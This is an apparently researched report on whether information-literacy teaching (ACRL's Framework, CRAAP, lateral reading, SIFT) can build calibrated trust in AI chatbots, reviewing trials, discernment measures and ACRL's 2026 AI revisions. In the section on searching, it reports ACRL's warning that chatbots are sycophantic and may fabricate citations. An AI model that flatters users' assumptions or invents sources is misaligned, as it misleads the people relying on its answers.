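# Information literacy as a model for teaching calibrated trust in AI

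## What are information literacy and calibrated trust?

Information literacy is the ability to find information, judge it and use it. Librarians in American colleges have taught it for decades, largely by training students to ask who wrote a source, why, and what other people say about it. The term "calibrated trust" comes from engineers and psychologists who study automation, and it means trust that matches what a machine can do. A pilot with calibrated trust relies on the autopilot in conditions it handles well and takes over in others.

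Information literacy and calibrated trust both apply to AI chatbots, because people consult chatbots as sources and chatbots are also machines with error rates. Librarians have long taught doubt and verification, so their approach might also teach people to rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

### From skills to core ideas

The main professional body in the field is the Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), a division of the American Library Association. In January 2000 its board approved the *Information Literacy Competency Standards for Higher Education*. The document sets out five standards, which are divided into 22 performance indicators and then into outcomes that a teacher can check. It defines an information-literate student as one who works out what information a task needs, finds it efficiently, evaluates it, uses it for a purpose and understands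 the legal and social issues around it. Many outcomes are concrete, such as listing synonyms for a search term or building a query with Boolean operators (the "and", "or" and "not" of a database search). A few are more demanding, such as forming new hypotheses from what one has read. Regional accrediting bodies adopted and adapted the Standards, which gave librarians a place in the curriculum.

A student can perform a list of skills without understanding why they matter. In Miller, Ross and Maye's *The Framework's Next Chapter*, a 2026 interview, Leslie Ross, a librarian who co-led the latest revision of ACRL's guidance, calls the Standards excellent but says a student can mimic a skill and miss the concept behind it.

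ACRL began reviewing the Standards in 2011, and a year later the reviewers recommended significant changes. A second task force, formed in 2013, wrote a different kind of document, the *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2015). It published three drafts in 2014 and collected 562 responses through its feedback forms. The board "filed" the Framework in February 2015, a parliamentary step that allowed later changes without a board vote, and adopted it in January 2016. That June ACRL rescinded the Standards. According to *Turning inward*, an essay in ACRL's magazine, many librarians were startled when the Framework suddenly became their main guide. The current edition, ACRL's *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2026), keeps the same six core ideas and adds material on AI.

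ACRL calls each core idea a frame, and treats it as a threshold concept: an idea that, once grasped, changes how a learner sees the whole field. Under each frame come knowledge practices, meaning what a learner who has grasped the idea can do, and dispositions, meaning the attitudes that go with it. Under the frame on authority, for instance, one knowledge practice is using research tools to establish how credible a source is, and one disposition is keeping an open mind when perspectives conflict. The six frames, in ACRL's alphabetical order, come down to this:

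- *Authority Is Constructed and Contextual.* Communities decide whom they count as an authority, and how much authority a reader needs depends on the question. A neighbour who has kept bees for thirty years is a fine authority on when the local hives swarm, and a poor one on whether infants can eat honey.
- *Information Creation as a Process.* How people made a piece of information says more about it than its format does. A post written ten minutes after an earthquake and a geological survey's report a year later may both reach the reader as a web page.
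- *Information Has Value.* People produce, sell and withhold information for money and influence as well as to inform. The website that ranks mattresses may earn a commission on the one it puts first.
- *Research as Inquiry.* Answers lead to further questions. A gardener who looks up yellow tomato leaves learns that both overwatering and poor soil can cause them, and now has to find out which applies.
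- *Scholarship as Conversation.* Experts argue with one another over years, and any single work is one contribution to the argument. This week's headline about coffee and the heart reports one study among a great many.
- *Searching as Strategic Exploration.* The first search is seldom enough, and a good searcher changes both the words and the place. Someone with a sore knee may get only advertisements until a physiotherapist supplies the medical name of the complaint.

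The move to core ideas had drawbacks. Sara Miller, who led the revision with Ross, says in the same interview that threshold concepts are difficult to assess because they are habits of mind that develop over time. ACRL also warned against trying to teach the Framework in a single session, while acknowledging that many librarians get only one session with a class. Students therefore often take away something smaller and easier to remember.

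### Checklists, lateral reading and SIFT

Many students have been taught a narrower form of information literacy, the CRAAP test, which the librarian Sarah Blakeslee described in *The CRAAP Test* (2004). The letters stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. *Evaluating Information* (2010), from the Meriam Library at California State University, Chico, lists several questions under each word, such as when the information appeared, what the author's credentials are, whether the web address ends in .com or .edu, and whether there are spelling mistakes. Twenty years after Blakeslee's article, Jaeger-McEnroe's *Rethinking Authority and Bias* still describes CRAAP as a commonly taught method.

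A reader can answer most of its questions without leaving the page, so whoever built the page controls those answers. One question does require the reader to verify the information in another source.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, they had ten minutes to compare articles on school bullying from two organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's flagship journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has perhaps 200 to 500 members. The College's site has an official-looking logo, a motto and a bland "About Us" page.

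Every fact checker rated the Academy as more reliable. The historians often thought both were reliable, and the students overwhelmingly preferred the College. Wineburg and McGrew also scored each person's conclusions about the College's site from 0 (wrong) to 2 (specific and correct). The fact checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

Historians and students tended to read vertically, staying on the site and studying its features. Fact checkers read laterally, leaving the page almost at once to see what other sources said about it. One of them spent eight seconds on the College's page, searched for the organisation's name, and returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds knowing who was behind it. With 45 participants, ten of them professional fact checkers, the study is good evidence of what skilled people do, but it doesn't show whether a class can learn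 the habit.

Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, turned the habit into a routine for beginners. He had been teaching "four moves" since 2017, and Caulfield (2019), in *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym*, gave them a name that students could remember. According to the project page *SIFT*, he meant the moves to replace checklists such as CRAAP, whose criteria he traced to the rules by which libraries choose books for their shelves. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, explains them with examples:

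- Stop. Before reading or sharing, ask whether you know the source and its reputation. Stop again if the checking itself has wandered off into tangents.
- Investigate the source. Anyone watching a video on the benefits of milk should know if the dairy industry made it. Sixty seconds is usually enough.
- Find better coverage. If the Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas are extinct, forget the foundation and look for the best reporting on the claim.
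- Trace claims, quotes and media to the original context. If an article cites research in favour of a new treatment, open the research and see whether it supports the article.

Lateral reading underlies at least two of these moves. Caulfield writes that the moves usually restore context lost on the web, which is a more modest aim than sorting true from false. Knowing that a claim comes from a Nobel laureate or the dairy industry, for example, does not settle whether it is true.

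### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), gives examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. Pilots left the autopilot in charge while it crashed their Airbus A320. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and lost the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

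Lee and See separate trust from reliance to describe both failures. Trust is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed if things go wrong. It is an attitude, while reliance is what the person then does. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions become actions only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person can also distrust a system and still have to use it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may rely on a system just to save time or reduce their workload. So a survey of how much people trust AI does not measure what they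 do with its answers.

Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right.

| | The user accepts the output | The user rejects the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output is right | appropriate reliance | underreliance |
| The output is wrong | overreliance | appropriate rejection |

Some researchers extend the term "overreliance" to include letting a machine make a decision that a person should make. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes this in its definition and gives an example of overreliance in which a doctor accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms.

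A count of correct answers does not show whether a user can tell good output from bad. If a system is right 90 times in 100 and a user accepts every answer, the user gets 90 correct answers with no underreliance, but also accepts all ten errors and has exercised no judgement. Raees and Papangelis call this mere compliance. They favour a definition under which reliance is appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

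Lee and See describe appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. Calibration on average is not enough. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time about capital cities and 55% of the time about case law, and a user expects it to be right 75% of the time on everything. The user's expectation is correct on average across the two subjects, but they will doubt good answers about capitals and accept bad ones about the law. "Calibrated trust", as people now use the term for AI, therefore has to include all three properties, so that trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand.

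More suspicious users are not necessarily better calibrated. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

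### How a language model answers, and errs

The AI systems in this report are mostly chatbots built on language models. A language model is a program that calculates which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, turns it into an assistant. It produces an answer one word or fragment at a time, adding each to the text before calculating the next.

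When an answer comes from training alone, the system looks nothing up. What the model has absorbed about the subject is stored in its internal numbers, so there is no stored page behind a given sentence. For a grounded answer, the system first searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes from those passages, usually with links the user can open. The passages may still be wrong, or the model may misreport them.

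A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two causes, one of which is statistical. If nothing in the training text distinguishes true statements from false ones of the same form, such as statements of an obscure person's birthday, the model will produce some false ones.

The other cause is the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, so tuning a model for high scores also tunes it to guess. If tests deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would earn an average of 0.2 − (0.8 × 0.25) = 0 points, no more than "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the leading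 tests rather than only add new tests for hallucination.

Better scoring may reduce the problem without removing it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and concludes that, if so, the practical goal is to manage and disclose errors. These errors are hard for users to spot because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident prose as facts. Professionals miss them too. In one case, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist.

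### Judging a source and judging a system

In information literacy, at least as it is taught in classrooms, students judge one page, author or claim at a time. Research on automation instead examines how reliable a system is over many outputs, and whether people's reliance on it changes to match.

They also draw on different evidence. Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Librarians mostly ask about the last two, such as who made a source, how, and why, while automation researchers can often measure performance directly. The approaches overlap, since Caulfield counts a publisher's record of accuracy as part of the context a reader should recover, and Lee and See give reputation and even gossip a role in how trust forms. But the difference in evidence affects how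 much one check can teach. The fact checker who spent eighty seconds looking into the American College of Pediatricians learned something that applied to every page on its site. A user who checks one chatbot answer and finds it correct has learned much less about the next one, because they need to know how often the system errs on questions of that kind, which a single answer can't show.

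## Does teaching people to evaluate sources improve their judgement?

A lesson on evaluating sources can reduce the number of false claims people believe just by making them doubt everything. Researchers can't distinguish this effect from better judgement if they measure only belief in false claims.

### Discernment and scepticism

Suppose three people use an AI system that gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. User A accepts all 100. User B accepts 76 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. User C accepts 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones.

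| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User A | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 points |
| User B | 76 of 80 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 45 points |
| User C | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 points |

Discernment is the gap between how often a person accepts correct information and how often they accept incorrect information. B and C accept the same number of errors, so they would get the same score if we only counted errors. But C rejected half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. A and C both have zero discernment, although A trusts everything and C is quite suspicious.

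Many researchers separate the two qualities with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. In its vocabulary, as *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* explains, accepting true information is a hit and accepting false information is a false alarm. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the two formulas:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
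- response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. User B has a d′ of 1.64 and a c of −0.82, and the negative c means that B leans towards acceptance. User C scores 0 on both. The formulas don't work for user A, because z is infinite at 100%. A lesson that raises c without changing d′ has only taught people to be more suspicious.

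Most people don't need to be more suspicious when they read the news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), covers 194,438 people in 40 countries. They rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and were slightly better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. In conversation, people seem to lean towards belief instead. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* cites research in which people believe what others tell them by default, and become worse at recognising true messages once an experimenter has made them suspicious. A chatbot presents facts in conversation, so it isn't obvious whether its users will lean towards doubt or belief.

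### Measures of reliance on AI

Experiments on AI advice often ask a person to answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

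If someone guesses that a train journey takes four hours, gets an estimate of six from the AI and settles on five and a half, their weight of advice is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure.

Both measures show how much people rely on the AI, but they don't account for whether the AI was right. Researchers use two other scores for that. Correct reliance on the AI is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Correct self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

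Suppose Maya and Tom each disagree with an AI on 50 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 30 of them. Maya switches to the AI's answer on 24 of those 30, and on 6 of the 20 where the AI is wrong. Tom switches on 18 and 12. Both switch 30 times, a switch fraction of 0.6. Maya scores 80% for correct reliance on the AI and 70% for correct self-reliance, while Tom scores 60% and 40%. Discernment in these disagreements is the switch rate when the AI is right minus the switch rate when it is wrong, which is 80 − 30 = 50 points for Maya and 60 − 60 = 0 for Tom.

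These measures all require a person's initial answer, which people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often don't have. Discernment can be measured without one, and trials of lessons about news and websites commonly use it, so it is the easiest measure from those trials to apply to AI.

### Trials of lateral reading

Besides the task about rival paediatricians' organisations, Wineburg and McGrew gave professional fact checkers, historians and Stanford students an article from minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages would raise American food prices and eliminate jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a non-profit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, is behind both the site and the Institute. Fact checkers took 51 seconds on average to find the Institute, historians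 3 minutes 40 seconds, and students 5 minutes 18 seconds. Every fact checker then found the firm, compared with six of the ten historians and 40% of the students.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of lateral reading lessons in high school government classes in an urban school district. The researchers trained the teachers, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months. They compared these students with matched students in other classes. A later review counts the trial among those in which lateral reading lessons worked. The setting is a strength because ordinary teachers gave the lessons in a required course. However, matching is weaker than random assignment because classes that look alike on paper can still differ.

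*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) tested Caulfield's four moves, the forerunner of SIFT, on 230 first-year students at an open-admission university. (Caulfield is a co-author.) Four instructors each taught the same civics course with and without the moves. The 136 students who learned them had three class sessions of instruction, three of practice on stories about immigration, and three online homework assignments. The other 94 had the usual civics lessons.

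Before and after the instruction, everyone judged four pieces of online content and explained their verdicts. Some of the content was sound, including a true news story about a school district that armed its students with rocks. A student who doubted everything would have misjudged that story. Graders scored each explanation from 0 to 4, and a 4 required both a search beyond the page and a correct verdict.

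| | Taught the moves | Usual lessons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score before | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Average score after | 2.22 | 1.15 |
| Problems with full marks after, out of 4 | 1.07 | 0.03 |

The lessons clearly changed what students did, but the results were still modest. After six sessions, students earned full marks on about one problem in four, and 39% of them didn't earn full marks on any. The rate of full marks ranged from 44% on news stories to 14% on material from advocacy groups, such as a tweet about gun owners' views. The scoring may somewhat overstate the lessons' effect, since a student who searched but didn't mention it in the explanation would have lost marks.

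Brodsky and colleagues also found that students do not report their own habits accurately. At the start of term, students said they used such checks between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7% earned full marks on at least one problem. They answered 74% of the questions on a general media literacy test correctly, but their scores did not predict who would later search and reach the right verdict. Using a questionnaire to measure a course's success could therefore miss what students do in practice.

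Test scores don't show why so many students fail to pick up the habit. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), in the *American Educational Research Journal*, examines how students reason about digital sources and claims during the lateral reading lessons.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, a meta-analysis of 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants. It compares lateral reading with three older approaches that were developed mostly around printed documents. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, with taught groups scoring 0.55 standard deviations higher than untaught groups (g = 0.55). That would put the average taught student ahead of about 71% of untaught students. The average effects of the older approaches ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. The uncertainty ranges around these estimates overlap, so lateral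 reading is probably, but not certainly, the most effective of the four.

Across all the approaches, the lessons improved people's search behaviour (an effect size of 0.51) more than their judgement of whether a source is credible (0.29). For AI, that judgement matters more, because a user can check an answer diligently and still accept it when it is wrong.

The results also varied so widely that Fendt and colleagues expect a new study's result to fall anywhere between −0.33, a mild harm, and 1.17, a very large benefit. They think publication bias is unlikely. One of their tests alone would make me less sure of that, but the several others they ran reassure me.

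That test, a z-curve, uses the significant results to estimate what share of all the results should have been significant. The estimate was 16%, but 51% actually were. Such a gap can mean that non-significant results went unpublished, so the true average may be lower than the published one.

Few of these trials show how long the benefit lasts. Brodsky and colleagues gave their final test in week 10 of the term, two or three weeks after the last practice sessions, and say that later research must establish whether the gains persist. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with a follow-up, on a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. Some learned to investigate a news outlet by lateral reading, and others learned to search for the specific claim. Both trained groups improved slightly in discernment, though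 not on every measure. Two weeks later all groups, including the untrained one, had improved and were no longer statistically distinguishable. Perhaps taking the test was useful practice. The trial provides no evidence that one short lesson has a lasting effect.

### Checklists and the risk of cynicism

Checklists such as CRAAP direct readers' attention to the page itself, which can mislead them. In Wineburg and McGrew's study, seven of the ten historians remarked on the references at the bottom of an article from the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group, and took the citations to real journals as a sign of legitimacy. Others were impressed by the .org address, the abstract or the doctor's name, and one student liked the lack of advertisements. Checklists encourage observations like these, which are sensible but led intelligent people to trust the group.

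*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* supports the same conclusion with a direct comparison. In an online experiment with 1,336 people, some participants learned to look for cues within the content, such as unusual formatting, and others learned to consult outside sources. Learning the cues made people more sceptical of both true and false news, while learning to consult outside sources raised trust in true news and lowered belief in false news. The experiment didn't test CRAAP by name, so it is only indirect evidence against that checklist.

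Other lessons have had the same side effect. Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2024), in *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, gave a short health-focused lesson to part of a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. The lesson made them more sceptical of both inaccurate and accurate cancer news.

Researchers disagree about whether "inoculation" improves people's judgement or only makes them more sceptical. Inoculation teaches people to recognise common manipulation tricks before they meet them, for instance through a browser game called *Bad News*. *Re-examining the bad news game* summarises the case against it. In an early study of about 14,000 players, which had no control group, the game increased players' general readiness to call news false (d = 0.40) more than twice as much as their ability to tell true from false (d = 0.17). A 2023 reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian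 and Higham found that, in all but two cases, inoculation made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* and reached the opposite conclusion. Games and videos both improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information, without making them more sceptical overall. The earlier reanalysis covered just eight studies, as Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation*. The larger dataset deserves more weight, although one of its analysts, Sander van der Linden, also co-wrote the early study of the game.

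A recent experiment suggests how to avoid the side effect. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a briefing to teach American adults the persuasion strategies that recur in false claims, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. The full version added a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. The 749 participants, randomly assigned to five conditions, then rated true claims and AI-written false ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

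On average, the full briefing widened the gap in belief between true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics and close to zero for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in every condition. The reminder mattered more when Guo and colleagues gave the briefing to language models. Without it, the briefing made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash more doubtful of true claims and no better at rejecting false ones.

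Some lessons in checking sources may make people cynical, but this is not inevitable. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 49 experiments, found a larger effect on discernment (d = 0.76) than on belief in misinformation (d = 0.27), which would be surprising if the lessons had taught only doubt. However, the two averages may come from different experiments, and Pfänder and Altay wrote in mid-2025 that it was still unclear whether such lessons improve discernment or just make people more sceptical.

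### When searching makes people believe false news

Leaving the page to search online can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, with and without encouragement to search online. Professional fact checkers judged the same articles to establish which were true. In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false articles.

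The second experiment shows this most clearly, because the same people judged an article before and after searching. Among those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their verdict to "true" after the search. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their verdict the other way. The effect was similar in the third experiment, three to six months after publication, when fact-checks had had time to appear.

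Searching usually raised belief in true articles too. Subtracting the effect for false articles from the effect for true ones gives a rough estimate of the change in discernment, although Aslett and colleagues did not test this difference.

| Experiment | Belief in false articles | Belief in true articles | Discernment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1.5 points |
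| 2. Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, search required | +10.7 | +15 | +4.3 |

Searching mostly made people more willing to believe what they had read, whether or not it was true. A lesson can also fail in the opposite way, by making people doubt everything. Measuring discernment, or how well people tell true claims from false ones, reveals both problems.

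The fifth experiment suggests a reason. A browser extension recorded the Google results that participants saw. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a fair share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't control who saw which results, but the search terms help to explain it. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those that included "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so searches for it led to sites that did. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of their results pages included unreliable sites, compared with 21% for other searches.

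One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians made a similar mistake. She searched for the name of the minimum wage site and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate.

Aslett and colleagues encouraged people to search, which is much less than giving them a course in lateral reading. Fact checkers look over the results before choosing one, and they often search for the organisation rather than its claim. In their fifth experiment, people with more digital literacy were less likely to paste in the headline. The German trial, which did teach people how to search, showed no sign of backfiring. Aslett and colleagues' finding is therefore a strong argument against telling people to "just look it up", but a weaker one against teaching them how.

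### From news stories to AI answers

These findings give some grounds for optimism about teaching people to judge AI answers. Lessons can change how people check claims, and the better ones improve discernment without making people cynical. The gain on unfamiliar claims matters especially because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. But the effects on judgement are small to moderate and may fade within weeks. They were also measured on text written by people or, in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, on falsehoods that an AI wrote on request. None of these trials measured whether people accept a chatbot's right answers and reject its unintended errors. That evidence has to come from trials of SIFT on AI answers and of AI literacy courses.

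The finding that people are good at telling true news from false may not carry over to AI answers either. It concerns stories that fact checkers singled out as false, many of them outlandish or politically charged. A wrong date or dosage in an otherwise sound answer gives readers far fewer clues that something is wrong.

The claims used to test such lessons and the answers an AI gives also differ in how often they are wrong. Participants in Guo and colleagues' experiment each saw 7 true claims and 13 false ones. A lesson that made people ten percentage points less likely to accept any claim, true or false, would lead each participant to accept on average 0.7 fewer true claims and 1.3 fewer false ones, so it would appear to improve their judgement. With an AI that is right 80 times in 100, the same lesson would lead people to accept 8 fewer right answers and 2 fewer wrong ones per 100. If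 the AI is right 95 times in 100, they would accept 9.5 fewer right answers and 0.5 fewer wrong ones.

The added doubt could still be worthwhile where mistakes are dangerous. In the last case, it does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. This may be true of a drug dose but is unlikely for a film's release date. A teacher who adapts a lesson about false news to AI therefore needs to know roughly how often the AI is wrong on the task at hand and how much harm its errors do.

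## How has the Framework for Information Literacy been extended to AI?

On 2 September 2026, ACRL's board approved a revised Framework that mentions AI under all six of its frames, giving librarians official wording to use in planning college lessons on AI. Most of the additions are warnings, but some are unqualified statements about what AI cannot do, and a few of those already look doubtful. Librarians still disagree about whether the Framework is the right place to teach about AI.

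### The revision

On 24 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, ACRL's board asked for a review of the Framework. It wanted a working group to check whether the Framework still reflected current thinking, and suggested reviewing it with equity and generative AI in mind. The board hoped the group would finish by June 2025.

It took more than a year longer. In the interview by Miller and colleagues, the task force's leaders explain that it spent its first year on a survey, focus groups and a literature review. They concluded that the Framework had largely held up and did not need a full rewrite, although some passages were unclear and librarians were unsure where subjects such as AI, sustainability and civil discourse fitted in. The task force released a draft on 10 April 2026. Librarians had four weeks to comment through a form and could also join one of two webinars advertised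 in *Call for Feedback* (Edwards, 2026). The board voted online in mid-August.

The task force's main decision was to keep the six frames and add AI to them as examples. Sara Miller, one of its leaders, argues that the frames still give enough context for studying AI because they describe ideas that underlie all of information literacy and don't depend on a particular technology. If AI changes enough that learners must understand something new about information, ACRL can add another frame. Because the technology is developing rapidly, the revised text names no products and uses the umbrella term "emerging technologies", which includes all types of AI.

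Keeping the six frames spares librarians from rebuilding courses already organised around them. But the advice on AI is scattered across dozens of bullet points, and no single passage deals with when to rely on AI.

### What the frames now contain on AI

Under "Authority Is Constructed and Contextual", ACRL warns that AI can seem neutral or authoritative even when undisclosed data practices and algorithms reproduce bias and misinformation. A student who asks a chatbot which of two economists has the better theory of inflation can't see which texts shaped the answer. Learners should also understand that generative AI is not inherently authoritative and cannot critically evaluate information.

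"Information Creation as a Process" has gentler wording. Learners should recognise that AI-generated information draws on information people created, and that the two differ in quality and usefulness. They should "evaluate each accordingly". ACRL doesn't say here which is better.

Under "Information Has Value", learners compare AI-generated information with what people find themselves, considering speed, reliability, quality and environmental impact. They also disclose their use of AI and consider whether their own data might be used for training. Garner had argued in *Information as Currency* that this frame was developed when readers could identify creators and trace sources, which generative AI makes harder. The revision only partly answers that objection, because ACRL still expects students to credit other people's original ideas, and disclosing that a chatbot helped does not reveal whose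 ideas it passed on.

The only sentence on AI under "Research as Inquiry" states that AI tools can help people question, explore and refine ideas, but cannot replace critical thinking and human-led inquiry because their outputs are "derivative". Under "Scholarship as Conversation", learners should acknowledge the AI tools they used, recognise that a human scholar and a tool that summarises research contribute differently to a debate, and value human-created sources over generated ones for original thought and critical research.

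"Searching as Strategic Exploration" has the most on AI and the most practical advice. A search engine returns a list that the student has to sift, whereas a chatbot tends to return an answer, with much of the sifting already done. ACRL warns of several consequences:

- Chatbots are sycophantic, so they tend to give agreeable answers that support whatever the prompt assumes. Someone who asks why homework is harmful may get a list of harms.
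- Their answers may include fabricated citations.
- The answers can be homogeneous and "often separate from sources of evidence", so a student may not learn that the evidence is mixed.
- Asking AI for answers early in a project can let it set the direction of the research.

Most of these warnings suggest something a student can do, such as looking up each citation or asking for the strongest evidence on the other side. ACRL itself recommends varying prompts to get varied evidence. But the frames don't explain how to find out how often a system is wrong on a particular kind of question. The comparison of reliability under "Information Has Value" comes closest, but it contrasts AI-generated information in general with human research in general, and a teacher deciding how much doubt to encourage needs something more specific.

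### Do ACRL's verdicts on AI hold up?

In some of the new wording, ACRL goes beyond warnings and makes claims about what AI can do. It says that generative AI tools are not "capable of critically evaluating information", that their outputs are derivative, and that original thought and critical research "are functions of humans".

On 23 November 2026, less than twelve weeks after the board approved this wording, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, an algebraic relative of the better-known P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that some terms in the determinant have a minus sign. A computer can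 calculate the determinant quickly even for a large grid, but the proofs establish that no comparably quick method built from additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

"Derivative" could mean that AI output builds on what people wrote. Mathematicians also build on what people wrote, and the frame on scholarship describes research as people building on one another's work, so this can't be a reason why AI is unable to do research. "Derivative" could also mean that AI output contains nothing new, which would be a good reason, but the proofs show that this is false.

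The claim that AI can't critically evaluate information has a similar problem. Finding mistakes in published scholarship would count as critical evaluation if a graduate student did it, and AI agents have helped find them. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

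The advice to prefer human-created sources for original thought can also mislead. A student writing about VP and VNP in December 2026 who followed it literally would value an older survey, which describes the problem as open, over the proofs that settled it.

ACRL still has good reason to be cautious. Mathematics is unusual in having programs that reject a faulty step no matter who wrote it, whereas no program can check whether a historian has read the archives fairly. When AI has to judge work without such a program, it can do badly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang's rerun in November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found two newer models near chance and one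 below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested recent models on the group's own work and found that they struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Students rely on this kind of judgement when they ask a chatbot which of two articles makes the stronger case.

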